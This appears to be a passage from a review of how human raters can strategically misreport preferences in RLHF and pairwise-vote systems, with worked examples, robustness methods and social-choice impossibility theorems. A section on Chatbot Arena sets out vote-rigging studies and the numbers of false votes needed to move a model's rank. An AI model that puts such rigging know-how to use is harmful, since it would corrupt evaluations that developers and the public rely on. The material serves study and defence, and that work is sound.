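It is debatable whether this exaggeration counts as lying. The rater always names the option they prefer, and the formal definition counts that as a misreport only because an honest Bradley–Terry rater would sometimes name the other one. But it still changes the outcome if everyone does it. Suppose 60% of raters favour one option by 0.1 and the other 40% favour its rival by 3. If everyone answers honestly, the system chooses the rival 67% of the time. If everyone exaggerates fully, it chooses the rival only 40% of the time, because the labels no longer reflect how strong each rater's preference is.

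### Testing the premises

The equivalence holds only if each rater's utility is a weighted sum of the same features that the model uses. Suppose the model's only feature is length, and half the queries are medical questions and half are small talk. One rater values the longer answer at 3 on medical questions and the shorter answer at 1 in small talk. No single weight on length can represent both preferences. If the rater votes for the longer answer everywhere, the probability of a long answer rises by the same amount for both kinds of query, and the rater gains three times as much on medical questions as they lose in small talk. The rater therefore benefits from misreporting their small-talk preference, even though their choices are deterministic and the system samples its answers.

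Adding a feature for length on medical questions would remove the incentive to misreport in this case. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that richer features can accommodate many such tastes. But their guarantees are only approximate if the features leave out something people care about or if training changes the features, as it normally does in a real reward model. They leave measuring the resulting error to future work.

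The queries in training must also match those in use. In the A, B, C example, suppose the deployed system is only asked to choose between A and B. The group's false answers about C then do it no harm, because C never comes up, and its utility rises from 1.44 to 1.52. If the other two pairs come up equally often, lying benefits the group once more than about 65% of the queries are between A and B. A rater who knows that some training comparisons resemble nothing users will ask can lie on those comparisons without losing utility. Developers seldom know the future mix of queries exactly, and Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that even an approximation may be unavailable.

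The sampling assumption is probably the least realistic. If the system in the example faced all three pairs equally often but always picked the higher-scoring option, burying A would raise the group's utility from 1.33 to 1.67. Ordinary RLHF falls between sampling from the fitted probabilities and always picking the higher-scoring option. For a prompt with two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, the penalised policy at β = 1 chooses with exactly the fitted probabilities. At β = 0.1 it multiplies every score gap by ten before sampling, so it almost always picks the higher-scoring output. Real prompts also have far more than two possible outputs. The strategyproof limit is therefore better evidence about what makes lying unprofitable than about whether lying is unprofitable in current systems.

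Two smaller conditions also matter. The lottery is exact only if the fit has no penalty on the size of the weights, because a penalty shifts the impact vector by its strength times the fitted weights. A rater's share of the labels must not depend on their answers. On a service where people choose what to rate, someone can gain influence by answering more of the questions they care about.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a different setting, repeated curation, in which two parties' reported preferences shape the outputs a model eventually converges to. It shows that neither party can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports, if each judges the outcome by its average utility in the long run. The theorem covers two parties and the limit of the process, so it does not directly apply to a pool of raters labelling one batch of data.

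### Two rules that a rater can manipulate

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct manipulations of two methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then choose the best output outright. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and colleagues, maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. The examples assume unlimited data, so both methods learn the reported weights exactly and the caution has no effect.

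For the first method, take two outputs with two features each, F = (1/2, 1/2) and G = (3/4, 0). The first rater's true weights are (1, 0) and the second rater's are (0, 1).

- With honest reports, F gives each rater 1/2, a total of 1. G gives the first rater 3/4 and the second nothing. The method chooses F.
- The first rater then reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike the second feature. This cancels the second rater's liking for it, so the reported totals become 1/2 for F and 3/4 for G. The method chooses G.

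The first rater's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The lie keeps the rater's order of F and G but triples the reported gap, from 1/4 to 3/4, so the rater picks G about 68% of the time instead of 56%. Pooling both raters' comparisons into one fit would not prevent the problem if the system always used the higher-scoring output. With equal numbers of comparisons from each rater, F's share of the wins would fall from 53% to 47%, and the system would switch from F to G.

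The example for MaxMin-RLHF keeps the same outputs and first rater, but the second rater's true weights are (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, the method again chooses F, which gives both raters 1/2, whereas G would give the second only 3/8. If the first rater reports (1, −1), F appears to have no value to them. The reported minimum is then 0 for F and 3/8 for G, so the method chooses G and the first rater again gets 3/4.

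That last figure needs a qualification, because Kleine Buening and colleagues allow policies that randomise. Under the false report, a policy that produces F with probability 3/7 and G with probability 4/7 has a reported minimum of 3/7, which is better than G's 3/8. MaxMin-RLHF would choose that mixture, giving the first rater a true utility of about 0.64. A more extreme report of (1, −3) raises this to 0.70. The first rater does better still by understating their preferences. If they report (0.4, 0), F appears to be worth 0.2 to them and G 0.3. Both values are below the 3/8 that the second rater gets from G, so the first rater always looks worse off. The method then always produces G, the output that seems to help the first rater most, and they get the full 3/4.

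In this second example, the lie raises average utility from 1/2 to 9/16 if the method settles on G. But it leaves the worst-off rater, whom MaxMin-RLHF aims to protect, with less. Sun and colleagues, among others, try to counter the incentive to lie with payments.

### One rater against a hundred

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everyone else under Pessimistic Social Welfare. Their example has three features, and no rater gives the third any weight. A numerical version has 101 raters, and both the raters' weights and the outputs' features are vectors of length at most 1. One rater has weights (0, 1, 0), and each of the others has (0.01, 0, 0). Output F has features (0.9999, 0, 0), and output G has (0, 0.01, 0.99995).

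With honest reports, F is worth a total of 0.9999 to the hundred raters and G is worth 0.01 to the lone rater, so the method chooses F. The lone rater then reports (0, 0, 1), falsely claiming to value only the third feature. The other raters honestly report that they are indifferent to that feature, so nothing offsets the claim. G's reported total rises to 0.99995, just above F's, and the method switches to G. The lone rater gains 0.01, and the other hundred lose a total of 0.9999.

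The paper defines social welfare as the raters' average utility, but the proof uses the sum. The proof's conclusion that the loss can be as large as the scale allows rests on this sum falling from near 1 before the lie to near 0 after it. Dividing by the number of raters gives an average of 0.0099 before the lie and 0.0001 after it. Average utility still falls by 99%, and smaller values of G's second feature bring the fall arbitrarily close to 100%. But the absolute loss per rater is less than 0.01, rather than close to 1.

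No example of this kind could show a much larger loss in average utility. To make the method switch outputs, the liar's reported preference for the new output must at least equal the other raters' combined preference for the old one. With both lengths limited to 1, one rater can report a gap of at most 2, so a single lie can lower average utility by at most 2 divided by the number of raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". This is true of the ratio of achieved to possible welfare, but not of the loss in average utility when the pool of raters is large.

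The one rater can outweigh the hundred only because the hundred barely prefer F to G. In a direct comparison, each of them honestly picks F just 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 40,000 comparisons in total for a preference this slight to differ from chance by even one standard error. Still, the example identifies a real weakness, because a rater can put all their allowed influence behind a feature on which nobody else has a view, whereas other raters would oppose a false claim about a contested feature.

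### Small influence in large pools

When the system always uses the top output, one rater's false report can change the result only if the leading outputs are nearly tied. Suppose 10,000 other raters each cast one vote between two options. If each rater is equally likely to choose either option, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 0.8%. With a million raters, it is 0.08%. If each rater favours the first option with probability 55%, the chance of a tie among 10,000 is around 1 in 10²⁴.

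Similar results hold for voting rules that award points by rank, such as the Borda count. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) reviews them and credits Peleg with proving that, when voters' rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that one voter can manipulate the outcome goes to zero as the electorate grows.

Even in a large dataset, a few votes can determine which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, examined Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two language models and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models. Removing just 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. These results had a large influence on the ranking because they were very unlikely under the fitted model. On MT-bench, a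 smaller collection in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

The researchers found those two votes by searching the complete data for the most influential ones, which a rater cannot do in advance. Such votes are also easiest to find when scores are nearly equal. A user who just wants good answers loses little when two nearly equal models swap ranks, but a company that wants to advertise first place may care a great deal.

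Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, in reward modelling, usually no more than one person labels each comparison. A rater therefore often has the only say on a particular pair of outputs. But what the system learns about a general trait such as politeness comes from many pairs and many raters.

When the system samples its answers, each label shifts its behaviour slightly, whether or not the result is close. In a pool of 1,000 raters with equal shares, full exaggeration gains a rater at most 0.00028 in utility per query. Few people would exaggerate just to improve their own conversations with the system by that much. A rater who wants to influence what millions of other people read might, because the same shift applies to every conversation.

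### What raters know and what lying costs them

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule", but most paid raters have little occasion to learn it. Even a rater who knows the rule can lose by burying, because the result also depends on what other people report. Suppose that in the A, B, C example 40% of raters bury A below C to help B, and another 40% bury B below C to help A. The win totals become 1.03 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.07 for C. C now comes first, and B's supporters get a utility of 0 instead of the 1 they would have got if everyone had reported honestly.

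Exaggeration requires much less knowledge. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, it benefits a rater whatever the others report, so the rater only needs to know which option they prefer. Raters' ignorance about one another therefore protects a developer far better against burying than against exaggeration. Lying about the third feature takes an intermediate amount of knowledge, because the rater must know which outputs have that feature and that nobody else cares about it.

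Whether a false report benefits the rater also depends on the effort it takes. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model an annotator's strategy as a choice of both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. A lie that requires the rater to read two answers closely and work out which features they share takes at least as much work as an honest judgment, and a flat fee per comparison doesn't reward the effort in either case. A simpler lie, such as voting for whichever answer mentions a favourite product, may be quicker than judging the answers on their merits.

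### When raters coordinate

Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2019), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, define coalitional manipulation as a group misrepresenting its votes to secure an outcome that all its members prefer to the honest winner. A group can succeed where no member could alone. *The Impact of a Coalition* reviews results by Pritchard and Wilson, who found that under rules that award points by rank, a coalition's chance of success depends on how its size compares with the square root of the number of voters, because random differences between evenly matched options are about that size. The square root is 100 for 10,000 voters, or 1% of them, and 1,000 for a million voters, or 0.1%. A larger pool thus requires a larger coalition but a smaller share of the voters. This holds only when the options are evenly matched. If one option has a real lead, as A has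 in the worked example, the coalition must remain a fixed share of the pool as the pool grows.

Raters also gain more from exaggerating when they coordinate. If 250 of the 1,000 raters in the sampled system share a preference and all exaggerate it, each gains up to 0.07 per query, 250 times what they could gain alone, because each member benefits from every other member's exaggeration. The group can also divide the work, share what it knows about the rule and concentrate on pairs that few other people label. If the system is asked about the same pairs that the raters compared and samples its answers, the group cannot gain by burying A, and each additional member who does so adds to the loss.

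Even the strategyproof limit protects only against raters who act alone. Suppose two raters have equal shares and, when honest, always name the option they prefer. On one query, the first rater favours option 1 by 3 and the second favours option 2 by 1. On another, the first favours option 1 by 1 and the second favours option 2 by 3. If both are honest, the system picks each option with equal probability on both queries. If each instead names the other's preferred option on the query they care less about, each gains 1.5 on one query and loses 0.5 on the other. Either rater would do even better by answering honestly while the other kept to the trade, so it is likely to hold only if they can check each other's answers.

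## Telling strategic reports from noise, carelessness and attack

Raters may give a wrong answer without lying because they slip, click through without reading, or have no settled view to report. Others misreport on purpose to steer the system, and people who were never meant to be raters may send in votes to promote a product. These five causes produce different patterns in the data, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

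| Cause | What it predicts | Data that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary on repetition, mostly on close pairs, and favour nobody | Repeated questions |
| Low effort | Accuracy falls on every kind of question, even easy ones | Questions with known answers, response times, swapped order |
| No settled preference | Answers shift with wording and context, even among careful raters | Reworded and repeated questions |
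| Strategic misreport | Answers lean towards the rater's interest and change with the rater's influence | Comparisons of answers that count with answers that don't |
| Outside attack | Votes favour one item and come from accounts unlike those of ordinary users | Account histories, timing, voting patterns |

The line between strategic reporting and attack is blurred. A strategic rater belongs to the group whose preferences the developer wants to learn and cares how the system behaves, while an attacker usually profits in some other way, such as through a company's sales. A bribed rater falls in between, because they belong to the group but their motive comes from outside.

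### Random errors shrink a gap, and directed lies can reverse it

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and slips flip 20% of all answers at random. A keeps 80% of its own wins and gains 20% of B's, so its share becomes 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The Bradley–Terry gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49, but A stays ahead. In general, a flip rate of f turns a choice rate p into

1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2)

which stays on the same side of one half unless raters flip more than half of their answers. A developer who knows f can even undo the damage, because (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.70.

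Now suppose that 20% of the raters always report B, whatever they think, and the rest answer without error. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. If 30% of raters do this, it falls to 0.49 and the order reverses. Applying the correction for random flips to the 0.56 gives 0.60 instead of the true 0.70.

Carelessness works like random flipping if careless answers favour neither option. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models a user who picks the first answer with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the probability that a fully attentive user picks it and η runs from 0 for random choice to 1 for full attention. An η of 0.6 turns a p of 0.70 into 0.62. A rater who always clicks on the left is effectively choosing at random if the developer randomises which answer appears there. If the same system's answer always appears on the left, the rater's choices are biased towards that system.

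A changed ranking does not prove that anyone manipulated it, because even symmetric errors can change a ranking if they are more common in some comparisons than in others. Suppose that in the earlier example with three outputs, raters flip 30% of their answers at random, but only when comparing A with C. The rate for A over C falls from 80% to 62%. A's win total drops from 1.35 to 1.17, below B's 1.20, so the pooled fit ranks B first.

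Evenly spread errors can also reorder items that are nearly tied, because they shrink the gaps between them and add chance variation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes on a chatbot leaderboard with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places.

### Consistent answers can be false

Asking a rater the same question twice catches carelessness, but it is much worse at catching lies. An honest Bradley–Terry rater who picks A 60% of the time will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A rater with the same preference who exaggerates it to a log-odds gap of 3 picks A 95% of the time and repeats the answer 91% of the time, so a filter that keeps the more consistent rater would keep the one who exaggerates.

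The same difficulty arises in expert decision-making, where analysts commonly compute an index of how consistent an expert's pairwise judgments are and treat a good score as a sign of credibility. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (Strada and Kułakowski, 2022) points out that this practice assumes experts are honest and that their inconsistencies come from human error. The paper studies bribed experts who change selected judgments while trying to keep the index within the accepted limit. Its algorithms do not always succeed, but when they do, the manipulated judgments still pass the consistency check.

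Honest raters can also produce a stable, one-sided pattern. One may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and each may apply their reading consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that consistency checks cannot detect this kind of disagreement, and recommend statistical comparisons across groups or interviews with the raters. Poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't establish that reports are strategic either, since honest differences in taste also produce it.

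An experiment on incentives would be more informative. A developer could truthfully tell a random half of the raters that their answers will train the system, and the other half that theirs won't. Slips and unsettled views should be about equally common in both groups. If the first group took more care, it would answer more of the questions with known answers correctly. If its answers favoured its members' known interests more than the second group's did, strategic reporting would be the natural explanation. An 80% chance of detecting a shift in a choice rate from 60% to 65% would require about 1,500 independent answers per group, which is affordable by the standards of commercial labelling. Neither the leaderboard studies described below nor the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed contain such a comparison.

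### Limiting the damage or changing the incentive

Corruption-robust learning uses the reports as they are and tries to learn well even though some of them are bad. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), Mandal and colleagues let an adversary alter a fraction ε of the comparisons, either by flipping the answers or by tampering with the items compared. Their method estimates a range of plausible reward functions, then picks a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. Its performance guarantee weakens as ε grows.

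Bukharin and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), change the likelihood itself. They give each comparison its own correction term, δ, and charge for using it:

Σ [log σ(s(winner) − s(loser) + δ) − λ|δ|]

If an answer is very unlikely under the model, explaining it with a large δ gives a lower total loss than moving the scores. At the best δ, no single answer can pull on the scores with a force greater than λ. With λ = 0.5, the unlikely answer for C in the earlier example pulls with a force of 0.5 instead of 0.79.

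With this cap, B still comes first in the same example when a quarter of the raters bury A, but its lead falls from 0.07 to 0.03. Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true scores if the share of bad labels approaches zero as the dataset grows, so the proof does not cover a faction that remains a quarter of the pool. The cap also distorts the results when everyone is honest. If raters split 79–21 on a single pair, it treats part of the minority's dissent as error and fits a rate of 87%. A larger λ reduces this distortion but also makes the cap less effective against liars.

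More recent work tries to identify unreliable people instead of unreliable labels. Cai and Li propose showing users two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than a careless one, so the developer can use each user's record to estimate their attentiveness, η, and train only on the attentive users' choices. But the estimate also depends on how often the population prefers the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time may be fully attentive in a population that prefers it 60% of the time, or mostly inattentive (η = 0.2) in a population that always prefers it. Cai and Li suggest that experts could establish the population rate with a few tens of labels, but with 50 labels and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. For a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time,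 population rates within one standard error of 70% give values of η from 0.45 to 0.89. The ranking of users by η is more reliable than the individual estimates, provided that all users are asked similar questions.

The model cannot represent a user who lies on purpose, because η cannot be negative. A user who reversed every answer would look careless, and the filter would rightly drop them, but it would probably keep a user who lied selectively. Suppose an attentive user with 200 comparisons and a 70% rate lies on the ten that concern one political topic. Even if all ten lies go against the stronger model, the expected rate falls only to 66.5%, a drop of about one standard error. The filter also drops honest users who like the weaker model's style, because they look inattentive.

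Mechanism design instead changes the rules so that raters gain nothing by lying. Robust learning cannot correct a distortion that everyone shares. If all raters exaggerate, as they have reason to do when a system samples its answers from a pooled fit, there is no honest majority from which to recover the truth. But rules that make honesty the best policy for people who care about the system's behaviour won't influence a careless rater, or a company that earns far more from a high ranking than any rule could take away. Carelessness has to be addressed by rewarding effort and attacks by security, so a developer who faces all five causes needs more than one kind of protection.

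### Votes on a public leaderboard

The most detailed studies of false pairwise votes concern the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which hides each model's name until the user has voted. The stakes are high because every major AI lab uses the site, now called Arena, and its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

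*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank. The researchers replayed about 1.7 million past votes offline, added simulated votes by an attacker who could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time, and refitted the scores after every 1,000 interactions. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, about 0.2% of the votes on record. Moving a model one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on how close the neighbouring scores were and how many votes the models already had. At the bottom of the table, where models have fewer votes, 381 false votes lifted the lowest model tested by four places.

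Those totals leave out most of the attacker's work, because the site picks the models at random and an attacker has to go through many comparisons before the target appears. The 696 votes required about 45,000 interactions, and the 3,127 required 206,000. A site can therefore defend itself by limiting and monitoring interactions as well as votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran similar simulations on the same scale, with 129 models. Their "votes" are what the other study calls interactions, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. With 20,000 rigged votes, favouring the target only when it appeared raised it by about 4 places on average. Using every comparison raised it by about 10, because all the scores are fitted jointly and a vote between two other models also shifts the target's relative position.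 The targets were weaker models well down the table, where places are easier to gain than at the top. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. In a smaller simulation meant to be more realistic, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the gains averaged 3 to 5 places.

Both teams warned the operator before publishing, one in August 2024 and the other in September. The site already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and a system for detecting malicious users. The operator worked with the first team on further defences and began adding logins and a stronger bot test. That team also proposed a statistical test that flags accounts whose votes are improbable for an ordinary user. It found that adding noise to the published scores made malicious accounts easier to detect, although more noise also makes the public ranking less accurate.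 The researchers concede that no defence would stop a well-funded attacker who hired many real people, so the realistic aim is to make an attack expensive.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards any vote against a model that is strongly favoured to win based on current scores. When it removed votes against models with more than a 70% chance of winning, the gain from rigging fell from about 10 places to about 6. But the filter also discards honest votes. If a favourite's true win rate is 75%, a quarter of honest votes go against it, and discarding them all makes it look unbeatable.

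All of this shows that manipulation is possible and roughly how much it would take, but not that anyone has done it. The operator said in the first paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, though it could only know of attempts it detected. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have moved the rankings with automated votes and won money betting on them. The operator disputed that such votes would have got past its protections, so the claim is weak evidence either way.

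Removing two votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena, but that is not a sign of fraud. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* made no assumption about why people cast those votes, and the same check found fragile rankings on other public arenas. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader for images, 18 of 10,501 for web design and 61 of 24,469 for search. When an AI model did the judging on Chatbot Arena data, it took 9 of 49,938. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 game results changed the top team, and there is no need to suspect false scores. A small gap at the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking is fragile wherever the data come from. An attacker could exploit this, but it is mainly a reason for analysts to distrust narrow leads.

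Developers can also distort the ranking when every vote is sincere. Singh and colleagues describe large companies testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result, which favours whoever makes the most attempts.

### Raters whose answers train models

Evidence on the raters behind training data is mostly about carelessness and unsettled views. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two research datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated AI conversations or the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One annotator saw the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

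Forty-four of the PRISM inconsistencies involved the same prompt, response and model. The researchers judged that 25 of them reflected no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Four looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real view that had not yet settled. The researchers used the content of the exchange to separate the first two groups, so their finding that inconsistency on generic content always meant the absence of a preference is partly true by definition and adds little. They argue that inattention cannot explain all the inconsistency, since it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

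In PluriHarms, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The results also show that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

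It is also unclear which set of verdicts is better. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model. The study did not test for lies, so the 18.6% is not a rate of lying, but it does show that choosing which raters to trust can matter as much as many deliberate lies would. Since a liar can be more consistent than an honest rater, the filter could make lying more effective. If 10% of the raters are consistent liars and the developer removes the less consistent half of the pool, the liars make up 20% of what remains.

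Like most contract raters, these annotators, who had been recruited for research, had little to gain from any particular result. Their behaviour reveals much about noise in ordinary labelling but very little about what people do when they care about the outcome. Users who compare two answers inside a chatbot have more at stake, because they asked the questions and will keep using the product. Cai and Li observe that these users know their own needs better than a hired rater could, but have no supervisor and no incentive to answer carefully. Their method is designed to detect inattention and would not show how many users misreport to steer the model. Experiments that simulate lying, such as the fine-tuning experiment by Sun and colleagues, show what false reports would achieve if people made them.

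None of these studies documents a rater who misreported a preference to change how a trained model behaves, so the case for expecting strategic reports in training data rests on the theory and on the analogy with voting. The absence of documented cases is weak reassurance, since hardly anyone has looked for them with a method that could find them. The incentive to misreport also grows as more people learn that their answers shape systems they depend on.

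### Whether a directed report is a fault

Even a developer who could identify every directed report would still have to decide which ones to remove. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, whose decisions count because of who made them. Coyne does not discuss strategic reporting, but the three roles imply different verdicts on it.

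A rater who stands in for the designers is at fault whenever their report differs from what the designers would say, whether they are lying or sincerely following their own taste. Comparing the rater's answers with the designers' own labels is then a fair test. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Its developers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when selecting raters.

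When a rater is treated as a witness, how to judge a strategic answer depends on the subject. A strategic answer about a medication dose is false testimony, and an expert can check it. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, a strategic answer resembles lying to a pollster, since it distorts the estimate of what the community thinks but no outside fact exposes it. The usual checks can also do harm here. Coyne warns against using agreement between raters to validate this kind of evidence, because raters from a divided community should disagree.

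Strategic reports are hardest to judge when the raters serve as an authority. Coyne suggests this role for politically controversial questions and compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". Legislators trade votes and back compromises they don't like, and citizens often vote for their second choice to keep out their last, but few people would discard those votes. A developer who removed raters for voting tactically, or simply for disagreeing, would undermine the independence that gave their answers authority. But that authority also depends on the raters being a fair sample of the public, and a rater who exaggerates takes more than an equal share of influence. The fault lies largely with a rule that rewards exaggeration, and the remedy is to change how the developer combines the reports.

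Raters often cannot tell which role they have. Coyne cites InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether the rater should apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Two honest raters can read it differently and consistently give opposite answers. A developer would have to rule out such a misunderstanding before treating a one-sided record as manipulation.

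## Why guaranteed truthfulness can cost social welfare

A developer could try to remove the reason to lie by using a strategyproof training method, under which no rater ever gains from a false report. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that in the worst case, any such method achieves only 1/k of the social welfare of the best policy, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that would be 1%. Their argument builds on a 1970s theorem about voting.

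### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose seven people vote on A, B and C, and ties go to A. Three rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and the last ranks them C, B, A. If everyone names their favourite, A and B tie with three votes each and A wins. The last voter does better by naming B, which then wins 4–3. A Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, removes this voter's reason to lie, because B wins by 10 points to 9. But now any of the three voters who rank A first can make A win by reporting A, C, B, which takes a point from B and creates a tie.

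Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no reasonable rule avoids this problem under three premises:

- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always produce the same winner.

If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, whatever the others report. With only two options the theorem does not apply, and a simple majority vote is strategyproof. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that the theorem also holds for ballots that give each option a numerical score, so asking voters how strongly they feel doesn't help.

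### From a vote to a feedback problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by showing that a good strategyproof training method could be used to run a good strategyproof election, which the theorem rules out. They start with an election among m options and turn it into a feedback problem with a single prompt and one possible output for each option. Each output has its own feature, so a rater's weights can give every output any score. A voter's ranking becomes a set of scores, which are also the rater's utilities:

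- 1 for the first choice
- 1 − δ for the second choice, where δ is a very small number
- δ(m − j) for the option in place j, from the third place down.

With four outputs and δ = 0.01, the utilities are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. Each rater values two outputs almost equally and the other two hardly at all.

The election converts every ballot into scores, runs the training method on them and declares its output the winner. If a voter could gain from a false ballot, a rater could gain by answering from the corresponding false scores. So if the training method is strategyproof, the election is too. By the theorem, the election then has either a dictator or at most two options that can ever win.

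Suppose there are ten raters and the first is a dictator, whose top choice the method always selects. The dictator values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The method chooses A, which gives an average of 0.1, whereas B would have given 0.999. More generally, if there are k raters and the dictator values B at 1 − δ, then as δ shrinks, the dictatorship's share of the best possible average approaches 1/k and the loss approaches (k − 1)/k.

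The result can be even worse if only two outputs can ever win. Suppose these are A and B, and every rater ranks C first and D second. The method must then choose between two outputs that are worth almost nothing to anyone. This argument needs at least four outputs, because with three, one of the two possible winners would always be among a rater's top two.

The argument works for deterministic methods. It needs only one set of scores for each ranking, because a voter comparing two certain outcomes only has to know which one they prefer.

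### Policies that involve chance

However, most real methods involve chance, both in the raters' answers and in the outputs the trained system samples. The result for lotteries therefore matters most in practice.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that take rankings and return a lottery over the options. He called a rule unilateral if only one particular voter's ballot affects the lottery, and a duple if only two particular options can ever win. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a mixture of unilateral rules and duples, which draws one of them with fixed probabilities and applies it. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, explains that only one of these strategyproof rules also treats all voters alike and chooses any option that everyone ranks first. It is the uniform random dictatorship, which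 draws a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) credits Hylland and Nandeibam with a similar result for voters who may be indifferent between options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' preprint uses a lottery version of the theorem to cover randomised policies. In their example, each of the k raters has a different favourite, and all share the same second choice, b. Many outputs could serve as b, and a duple can only ever choose two of them, so they choose one that the duples almost never select. They treat the rest of the mixture as dictatorships, which always choose some rater's favourite. That favourite is worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the others, an average of about 1/k, while b would give everyone 1 − δ.

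But not all unilateral rules are dictatorships. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention a rule under which a coin toss decides between one voter's top two options. A developer could draw a rater at random and apply this rule to their ranking. No rater can gain by lying, because replacing either of their real top two with another option can only make their own lottery worse. In the example, b wins half the time under this rule. With ten raters, the average utility is about 0.55, far above the claimed limit of 0.10.

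Longer lists of near-ties fix this part of the proof. Suppose each rater ranks 99 outputs that only they like just above b, and values b almost as much. A strategyproof unilateral rule can't systematically favour a lower-ranked option over a higher-ranked one, so with suitable labels for the outputs, b wins at most about 1% of the time. Even longer lists bring the average utility back towards 1/k.

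### One utility scale for each ranking

The other difficulty is harder to repair. Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking, but the election built from the training method supplies only one set for each ranking. Someone who ranks A, B, C might value them at 1, 0.99 and 0, or at 1, 0.01 and 0, and two such voters will often disagree about which of two lotteries is better. A strategyproof training method guarantees that voters with the supplied utilities have no reason to lie, but it doesn't guarantee this for voters who have the same ranking and other utilities.

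Lederer uses a rule for three options to show that this difference matters. If one option beats both others in majority votes, the rule chooses it. Otherwise, all three have an equal chance. No voter can gain by lying if everyone's utilities are evenly spaced, such as 2, 1 and 0. Yet the rule isn't a mixture of unilateral rules and duples, and voters with other utilities can manipulate it.

The same thing can happen with the utilities that Kleine Buening and colleagues use. One example has ten raters and four outputs, with δ = 0.001. With probability 97%, the rule chooses the output that the most raters rank in their top two, breaking ties in a fixed order. With probability 3%, it picks a rater at random and chooses one of their top two outputs with equal probability.

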